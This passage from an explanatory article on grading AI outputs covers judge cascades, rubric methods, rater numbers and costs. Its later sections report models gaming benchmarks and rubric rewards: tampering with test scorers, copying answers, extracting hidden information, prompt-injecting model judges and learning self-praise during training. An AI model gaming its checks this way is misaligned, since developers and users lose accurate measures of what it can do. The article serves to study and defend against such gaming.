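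In a cascade, a cheap grader passes its uncertain verdicts to a better grader. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this saved money but added little accuracy. The best cascade beat the best single grader by 2.7 points, even though they chose its thresholds using the correct labels.

The gain was small because the graders made the same mistakes. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

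Some of these shared mistakes may be faults in the labels. The human label for a criterion with levels is the raters' average, rounded up when it falls halfway between two levels, as it did for 46.8% of the essay labels. If one rater gives level 3 and the other level 4, the label is 4, and a grader that gives 3 is counted as wrong even though it agrees with a trained rater. Graders that are all slightly stricter than the labels will share many errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that unstated rating conventions could explain part of the pattern.

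RuVerBench calls the overlap between the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 "surprisingly low", at 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. These figures may still be consistent with the previous result, because accurate graders make few errors, so even a small overlap can show that their errors are related. Two graders that are each wrong 8% of the time, independently, would share only about 4% of all the errors that either makes. If each were wrong 13% of the time, they would share about 7%. If RuVerBench measured overlap this way, its figures are about three or four times what independent errors would give.

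A panel of different models therefore provides less information than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes. By the standard formula, k correlated votes are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, where r is their average correlation. Nine votes are worth two when r is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/r, or about 2.3 votes.

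### Fixing the interpretation of a rubric

Evaluators can also improve accuracy by changing what the grader has to do. In RULERS, the method from *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, a model first turns the rubric into a detailed checklist, which the evaluator uses unchanged for every text. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites its evidence. Where possible, a program checks that the evidence is in the text. A formula based on 200 human-scored examples then converts the marks to the scale that people use.

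The researchers measured agreement with human scores using weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. The second row shows the model's direct scores after they were adjusted to the human scale using the same 200 examples.

| Method | Student essays | Summaries | English learners' essays | Text written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
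| Direct score | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Direct score, adjusted | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| RULERS | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

On the student essays, adjusting the scale provides about a third of the improvement. The rest comes from the checklist, the evidence and the more detailed marks these produce for the formula. On summaries, an older checklist method with the same adjustment reached 0.39, so RULERS gained almost nothing over it.

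It's less clear which part of the method matters. Removing the fixed checklist, the evidence or the final alignment with the human scale lowered agreement on the student essays by 0.02 to 0.05, but the standard errors of those reduced versions were 0.04 to 0.06. RULERS's scores stayed fairly stable when the rubric was reordered or reworded, as they should with a fixed checklist.

A small model with a careful procedure can beat a larger one without it, which may be the most useful result for an evaluator on a budget. On the student essays, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.68 with RULERS, while GPT-4o reached 0.44 with a direct score. The comparison is uneven because only the Llama setup used the 200 human scores. If each of those scores cost $4, they would add $800 to the cost. On summaries, the same small model did slightly worse with RULERS than with the older checklist method (0.21 against 0.26).

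### How many people to ask

All of these tests need human verdicts, and people disagree. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability. For a target of 0.75, it becomes

k = 3(1 − r) / r,

where r is now the reliability of a single rater. If r is 0.39, as in a large collection of rated drawings, five raters are enough. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests language models' drawings, uses 12. Its researchers ran a pilot with 30 drawings and planned for the low end of the estimated reliability. With 3,000 drawings, this comes to 36,000 ratings for each quality, so a modest increase in caution can be expensive.

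We can't tell from the formula whether to pay for more ratings per item or for more items. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice with simulations based on real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. They simulated two models, one slightly worse than the other, and looked for the cheapest set of human ratings that could reliably distinguish them.

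For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance. The cheapest design almost always had more than 10 raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's account of the work, Korn and Welty (2026) say that most researchers use one to five raters and that this is often too few.

Whether to add more items or more raters per item depends on the purpose of the ratings. If the evaluator wants to know how often a model matches the majority verdict, adding items generally helps more. If the model should reflect the whole range of opinion, for example that 60% of people find a comment offensive, each item needs many raters.

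An earlier study, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), reached a conclusion that looks like the opposite. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. This is what one should expect when the score is a simple average. With N items and K raters per item, the variance of the average is

(item variance) / N + (rater variance) / (N × K).

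If both variances are 1, then 1,000 ratings give a standard error of 0.045 when spread over 1,000 items with one rater each, and 0.105 when spread over 100 items with ten raters each.

This assumes new items are free, but expert tasks rarely are. If an item costs F to prepare and each rating costs c, the best number of raters per item is the square root of (F / c) × (rater variance / item variance). When an item costs $100, a rating costs $4 and the variances are equal, the best number is five. Expensive items therefore justify more raters per item, even if the evaluator only wants an average.

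Raters also carry habits, such as strictness, from item to item. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) included these habits in similar simulations, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on a set of chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 on toxic comments. More than 10 raters is therefore a reasonable starting point for matters of opinion, but not a safe general rule.

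### One cost model for the three methods

The total cost of a scoring method is

total = cost of writing + cost of checking and repairs + number of judgements × cost per judgement.

An oracle or a rubric with a model grader takes a lot of work to write, but little work to use after that. Comparison by an expert needs little preparation, but the expert has to do a lot of work for every judgement.

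Suppose a rubric for one task costs $250 to write and automatic grading costs $0.02 per answer, while an expert charges $4 to compare two answers. The rubric saves $3.98 per judgement, so it pays for itself after 250 / 3.98, or about 63 judgements. If the airline from the earlier example tests a new version of its assistant every night, that takes nine weeks. A benchmark that gives the task once to each of 20 models needs only 20 judgements if the expert compares each answer with a fixed baseline, which is too few to recover the cost of the rubric.

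If the expert compares every pair of models, the cost grows much faster. With m models there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 11 models need 55 comparisons ($220) and 12 need 66 ($264). The rubric becomes cheaper at 12 models.

The next table extends the example to 100 tasks, again with invented prices. An oracle costs $100 per task to write and $0.001 per answer to run. Repairs cost $2,000 for the oracles and $2,000 for the rubrics. The evaluator also spends $3,000 on expert checks of each model grader, enough to check 300 criteria at $10 each or 750 comparisons at $4 each. The holistic judge costs $0.01 per call and is called twice for each pair, once in each order.

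| Method | 5 models | 20 models | 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Rubric with a model grader | $30,010 | $30,040 | $30,100 |
| Holistic judge, every pair | $3,020 | $3,380 | $5,450 |
| Expert, every pair | $4,000 | $76,000 | $490,000 |
| Expert, fixed baseline | $2,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |

The holistic judge is much cheaper than a rubric at every size in the table, so choosing a rubric requires a reason other than cost, such as accuracy or being able to inspect the standard. Expert comparisons against a fixed baseline are also cheaper than rubrics here, even with 50 models. But JudgmentBench showed with lawyers that one expert comparison is weak evidence, and repeating each comparison three times would raise the cost for 50 models to $60,000.

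Having experts apply rubrics costs more than having them compare answers, since it took the lawyers in JudgmentBench more than twice as long. The difference in cost between human and model graders is much larger for long work, such as PaperBench's submissions.

The table may understate the upkeep of an oracle. In OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, for a total of at least 828 reviews. If each review took an hour at $49, the hourly rate RuVerBench uses, the audit would have cost at least about $40,600. A mathematics answer key usually needs much less work. Rubrics and judges need upkeep too. If a company withdraws the model that does the grading, the evaluator has to check a new one and regrade the saved answers.

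Under this cost model, it rarely makes sense to economise on calls to a rubric grader in a benchmark. In the example, writing the rubrics costs $25,000, while grading 2,000 answers costs $40, or $200 with five votes on every criterion. Long logs cost more to grade, but the conclusion is the same. With 20 criteria, separate calls on a log of 49,400 tokens use nearly a million tokens per answer. At an invented price of $1 per million tokens, that is about $1, compared with $0.05 if the grader sees all the criteria at once. Separate calls for 2,000 such logs would cost about $1,900 more, but RuVerBench found that combining the criteria reduced accuracy most on long logs.

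Training is different because a developer may grade millions of answers with the same rubrics. Grading 10 million answers at $0.02 each costs $200,000. A decision model at one twenty-ninth of the price, the ratio between Jev and Luna, would grade them for about $6,900. To save that much, a developer might accept slightly less accurate grading, provided the errors don't consistently reward the wrong behaviour.

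## How each kind of score is gamed

Cheap grading saves the most money in training, where a flawed score also does the most harm. Gaming a score means raising it without improving the quality it is meant to measure. A model can do this during a test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden information in METR's tasks. A model can also learn to do it in training, and a developer can do it by publishing only the most flattering of several scores.

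If one answer in a hundred exploits a flaw in a one-off test, the average score barely changes. In training, the developer repeatedly uses the score as a reward, and each time the model becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well, including answers that exploit the flaw.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method in all the training experiments below, works like this. The model writes a group of answers to the same task, and each answer gets an advantage:

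advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good answers, and the grader gives one an extra 0.05 points because it includes self-praise. That answer's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, and it would be the same with an extra 0.5 points because the size of the bonus cancels out. Real answers differ in quality, which reduces the effect of a small bonus, but a grader's preference can still affect training even when it is too slight to change the ranking.

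### Passing the check without doing the task

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley published an audit of eight well-known benchmarks for agents. The team built an agent that looked for flaws in the scoring and did not attempt the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100%, or nearly so, on six of the eight. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer.

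*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger audit by the same team. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark calculates its scores, look for known kinds of flaw, and build a working exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model taking the test. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, this time including OSWorld. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked on only some kinds of task.

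BenchJack found 219 flaws, which the team sorts into eight classes. The last column shows the number of benchmarks where each class was a main cause of the exploit. Some benchmarks had two main causes.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scoring program share an environment | 4 |
| Trust in unreliable output | The scorer accepts results that the agent can alter | 4 |
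| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the correct answers | 2 |
| Code execution | The scorer runs material that the agent supplied | 2 |
| Weak string matching | The right keywords earn credit without the right answer | 1 |
| Gaps in the logic | The check passes when something easier than the task is true | 1 |
| Prompt injection | Text in the answer acts as an instruction to a model judge | 0 |
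| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | 0 |

Most of the successful exploits worked because the agent could interfere with the scorer or its evidence, and had little to do with wrong answer keys or badly chosen tests. On SWE-bench Verified, nine lines of code made the tests report success whatever the program did, so better tests wouldn't have helped. An answer key is much harder to exploit this way if it is on a separate computer that receives only a number from the agent.

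The Berkeley agent was built to cheat, so its results don't show that published scores are inflated. But Wang and colleagues also collect cases where ordinary models gamed a test. IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' own histories. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%. METR found that OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the scoring in more than 30% of runs.

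The team also had a coding agent patch each benchmark, which stopped almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack searched again, it often found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four had features such as strong isolation and fixed scoring rules. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable. By then BenchJack could find no working exploit in WebArena or OSWorld, though another attacker might.

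Patches were easy to get around in benchmarks that ran the agent and the scorer in the same process. Wang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks need to be redesigned. They also offer a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for designers to answer before releasing a benchmark.

A secure benchmark can still have bad tests. SWE-bench Pro was one of the four benchmarks that responded well to patching, yet OpenAI found many broken tasks in it. Security also matters for rubric graders and holistic judges, because an agent that can alter the log they read can give even a perfect grader false evidence.

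### Answers written for the judge

In 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues tested a "null model" that gave the same response to every question and answered none of them. The response was designed to disrupt how a model judge read its prompt. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, they report that it achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The judge failed to separate its instructions from the material it was judging, which is a more basic problem than a preference for long or polished answers, and one that adjusting for length couldn't fix.

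The result applies to the judges and prompts of that time. In the Berkeley audit two years later, prompt injection was among the least severe classes of flaw and wasn't a main cause of any exploit. This is only mildly reassuring, because just one of the ten benchmarks, WebArena, is listed as using a model judge, and BenchJack had easier ways to exploit WebArena.

A model in training doesn't need to disrupt the judge's prompt, because it can learn what the judge likes. It's hard to study this with an ordinary judge, which has many biases at once, and nobody knows what score a perfect judge would give. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases of their own. In their testbed, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against a rubric and a second checks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise.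 The reward is

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers can then see when the reward rises without the rubric score. The bonus doesn't depend on any criterion, so a holistic judge with the same preference would create the same incentive.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, in eight runs, each pairing one of two kinds of task with one of four planted biases. The model learned to exploit the bias in six runs. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the favoured feature was too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

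The table shows the six runs. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 training steps, before any gaming. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means the feature was less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. The last column gives the trained model's score on a separate instruction-following test, or on HealthBench for the health tasks.

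| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step when gaming began | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | A set format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

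Within each kind of task, the model learned to exploit a bias sooner when the feature that bias rewarded was more common in good answers. Training rewards good answers, so it also reinforces features that tend to come with them. There were only six runs, but the model learned the biases in the same order when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. Habits that accompany good work are harder to detect because they look like part of it.

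Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. Without a planted bias, training raised the instruction score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With self-praise, both scores ended lower than the untrained model's.

Holistic judging did not reliably expose the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model from the instruction tasks scored 10.5, ahead of the cleanly trained model's 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judge shared some of the planted preferences. In the health runs, the cleanly trained model scored higher, at 10.6 against 8.5.

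### False credit under a weak grader

Experiments with planted biases show how gaming develops, but they don't measure how much of it an ordinary grader would cause. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this using graders without planted biases in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The model never saw the rubrics. In each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

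A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. A gap between the panel's scores and those used in training therefore comes from the grader, not the rubric.

The main measure is the share of false credit among newly credited criteria. Every 25 training steps, the model answers 300 test prompts. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader marks it as met now but marked it as not met 25 steps earlier. The credit is false if all three panel members say that the criterion isn't met. The rate is

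false credit among new credits = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of medical training with the weak grader, nearly two-thirds of the model's apparent progress at each checkpoint was false credit. This share rose by about as much in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, so the problem wasn't limited to the smallest model.

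These figures are higher than the grader's 82.9% agreement with the panel on medical criteria before training would suggest. The published table of grader errors lists 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives for GPT-4o-mini, as shares of all judgements. If 30% of the criteria were really met, the grader wrongly credited 10.3 / 70, or about 15%, of the unmet ones and wrongly denied credit on 6.8 / 30, or about 23%, of the met ones. Even 15% is far below 39%. New credits contain more mistakes because they include every criterion on which the grader has just switched to a wrong "met". Training then makes the answers that cause such mistakes more common.

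Part of the rise in the rate could also have a less worrying cause, which is that real learning has slowed. Suppose that between two checkpoints a model meets 60 new criteria and the grader wrongly credits it with another 40, so 40% of its new credits are false. If the model later meets only 20 new criteria and the grader again wrongly credits it with 40, the rate rises to 67%, although the grader makes no more mistakes than before.

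Other evidence suggests this isn't the whole explanation. The weak grader's scores kept rising until the end of training, but the panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, with a different grader, the same model rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

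Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases of false credit and found three recurring mistakes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | States the amount and the expiry date | "Your voucher is worth €200." |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Says that the customer must send proof of death | "We'll need some paperwork from you." |
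| Matching the topic and not the exact claim | 29.4% | Says that the voucher is valid for a year | "Your voucher has an expiry date." |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was almost the same. A stronger grader therefore makes fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds. Keeping "states the amount and the expiry date" as one criterion was defensible for the airline's test, but splitting it would be safer in training.

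GPT-5.4 explained each mistake and a smaller model sorted the explanations, so the exact shares depend on those two models. The panel is also fallible, as its unanimous rejections of answers from older models matched human experts' "fail" marks with a macro-F1 of about 0.80.

### A correct grader with an incomplete rubric

The strong grader solved most of this problem, but Mahmoud and colleagues found another when they compared the medical model trained with that grader against the untrained version. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

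The judges without the rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Criteria about correctness carried only 3.6%. No criterion had a negative weight, so an answer with a false statement could lose only the points for a criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements". During training, the answers became nearly three times as long. The share of "include" criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid"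 criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

This is the imbalance that *Eat Your Precision* warned about, and Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the model was gaming the rubric itself. They have strong evidence that the answers became longer and covered more, but it's less clear that the answers became worse.

The judges without a rubric still had criteria. Their instructions were to score conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That last instruction comes very close to describing the two models being compared. A judge with different instructions might have given more weight to completeness. On the other hand, judges often favour long answers, and these judges preferred the short ones.

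Second, the trained model's score on HealthBench rose from 0.214 to 0.316 by the end of the same run. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and the model hadn't trained on them. This isn't conclusive, because 76.1% of HealthBench's weight also rewards including something, so it may have the same blind spot. But its criteria are more balanced, and judgments made with and without the rubric disagreed much less there. Leaving out ties, judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 82% of the original ones. The overall score fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts.

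Third, the trained model may have made more mistakes simply because it said more. When its answers to a prompt met more of the "include" criteria, they also tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but there was almost no correlation with the share of claims that were wrong (−0.01). A longer answer with the same error rate gives a patient more correct advice and more wrong advice, and whether that is better depends on which advice is wrong.

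Nobody asked physicians to read both answers and choose the better one. Until someone does, the safest reading is that the trained model's rubric score greatly exaggerated its improvement. The model may even have become worse, most likely on the original prompts, where the rubrics were least balanced. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between runs could be due to chance.

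### Defences in training

The simplest defence is to have answers also graded by a second model, from a different family and not used in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark test answers every 20 steps. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every answer in training. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's score for the largest model climbed to 72%, while Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Stricter grading could explain why Sonnet's scores were lower, but not why they fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

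The second grader can miss mistakes it shares with the first. It also applies the same rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues found the imbalance in their rubrics only by asking judges to grade without them.

Rubric Dropout makes the target less predictable by leaving out a random part of the rubric, usually 30% to 50% of the criteria, at each training step. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, and tests still use the whole rubric. A generally better answer does well whichever criteria remain, but a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion is rewarded only when that criterion is kept.

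The table shows Sonnet's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the model without dropout was about 10 points better at its peak than the models with dropout were late in training, so stopping at the peak would have helped more than either dropout setting. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once. With the smallest model, dropping half the criteria didn't improve late results in medicine.

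Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If two criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time, and the shortcut still earns points the other 75%. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises the chance that both are dropped to 50%. This improved the results further in both subjects and at every model size.

To know when to stop, a developer needs a sign that the model has stopped improving. Mahmoud and colleagues found one that needs no grader. They show the model the rubric and have it write answers, then measure how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric in its prompt:

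gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write when shown it. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But with the strong grader, the gap kept improving to the end of training, while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. A developer can use the gap to detect that the model has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric is incomplete.

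Developers can also search the training log for signs of gaming. The CHERRL researchers built an agent that compares early and late answers, looks for a habit that becomes more common, and estimates when it began. The agent found the planted bias in all six runs, and its best version's estimate of the starting point was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that checked one step at a time missed the bias in three of the six runs. Real biases may be harder to find because they are subtler and several occur at once.

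### Defences in the rubric

An evaluator can also try to game the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method that improves model-written rubrics in up to seven rounds. In each round, one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that the answer's fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric until the bad answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria remain. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France gave full marks to an answer that correctly named Paris but placed it in Asia.

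Accuracy at picking the better of two answers averaged 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% with the original rubrics and 74.0% with the best alternative method. It was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing out full bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

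Models trained with the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all that adjusted for length or style. The researchers call this indirect evidence that the method reduces gaming. They didn't track false credit during training, and a model with thousands of attempts may find weaknesses that weren't found in seven rounds of attack.

When a rubric mostly rewards answers for what they include, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for faults or giving those criteria more weight, but they did not test this. Whether it works may depend on the grader. In JudgmentBench, GPT-5.4's penalties reversed the intended order of the legal answers, and a grader that misapplies penalties during training would teach the model to avoid harmless things.

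Hiding the criteria protects a test much better than it protects training. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the untrained medical model's prompt, its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75, about twice what training ever achieved without showing the rubric. Much of the improvement may be real, because a medical rubric contains a lot of medical advice, but a test that reveals its criteria no longer measures what the model knows. In training, the model can learn the criteria from the rewards alone, and all the false credit in that study arose while the rubric was hidden.

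### Finding and repairing the damage

Gaming an oracle usually leaves evidence, because an agent has to take some action to tamper with a test or copy an answer. An investigator who finds that action in the log can reproduce it and show it to a sceptic. But the score looks like an ordinary success, so it is hard to know when to look. Once the flaw is found, it can be pinpointed, though fixing it may mean rebuilding the benchmark. Most of the flaws BenchJack reports affected either a single task or every task, so one repair may fix a whole benchmark or only one task.

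When a model games a holistic judge, its answers may gradually become longer, more flattering or more alike. Nobody can say exactly when this became gaming, and the score doesn't show which feature the judge rewarded. CHERRL could separate gaming from real improvement only because its designers had added the bias themselves. The evaluator can change the prompt or replace the judge, but either change may introduce new preferences and shift every other score.

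If a model gets credit for rubric criteria its answer doesn't meet, another grader can identify those criteria, and the evaluator can rewrite them and regrade the saved answers. Regrading with the same rubric won't reveal that a model has exploited something the rubric omits. A holistic judge may notice this, so it can be useful as a check even when its scores are too easy to game for use as a reward.

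Regrading corrects a score but doesn't fix a model that has already learned to game it. The developer has to return to a version saved before the gaming began, if there is one, or train again with a better score.
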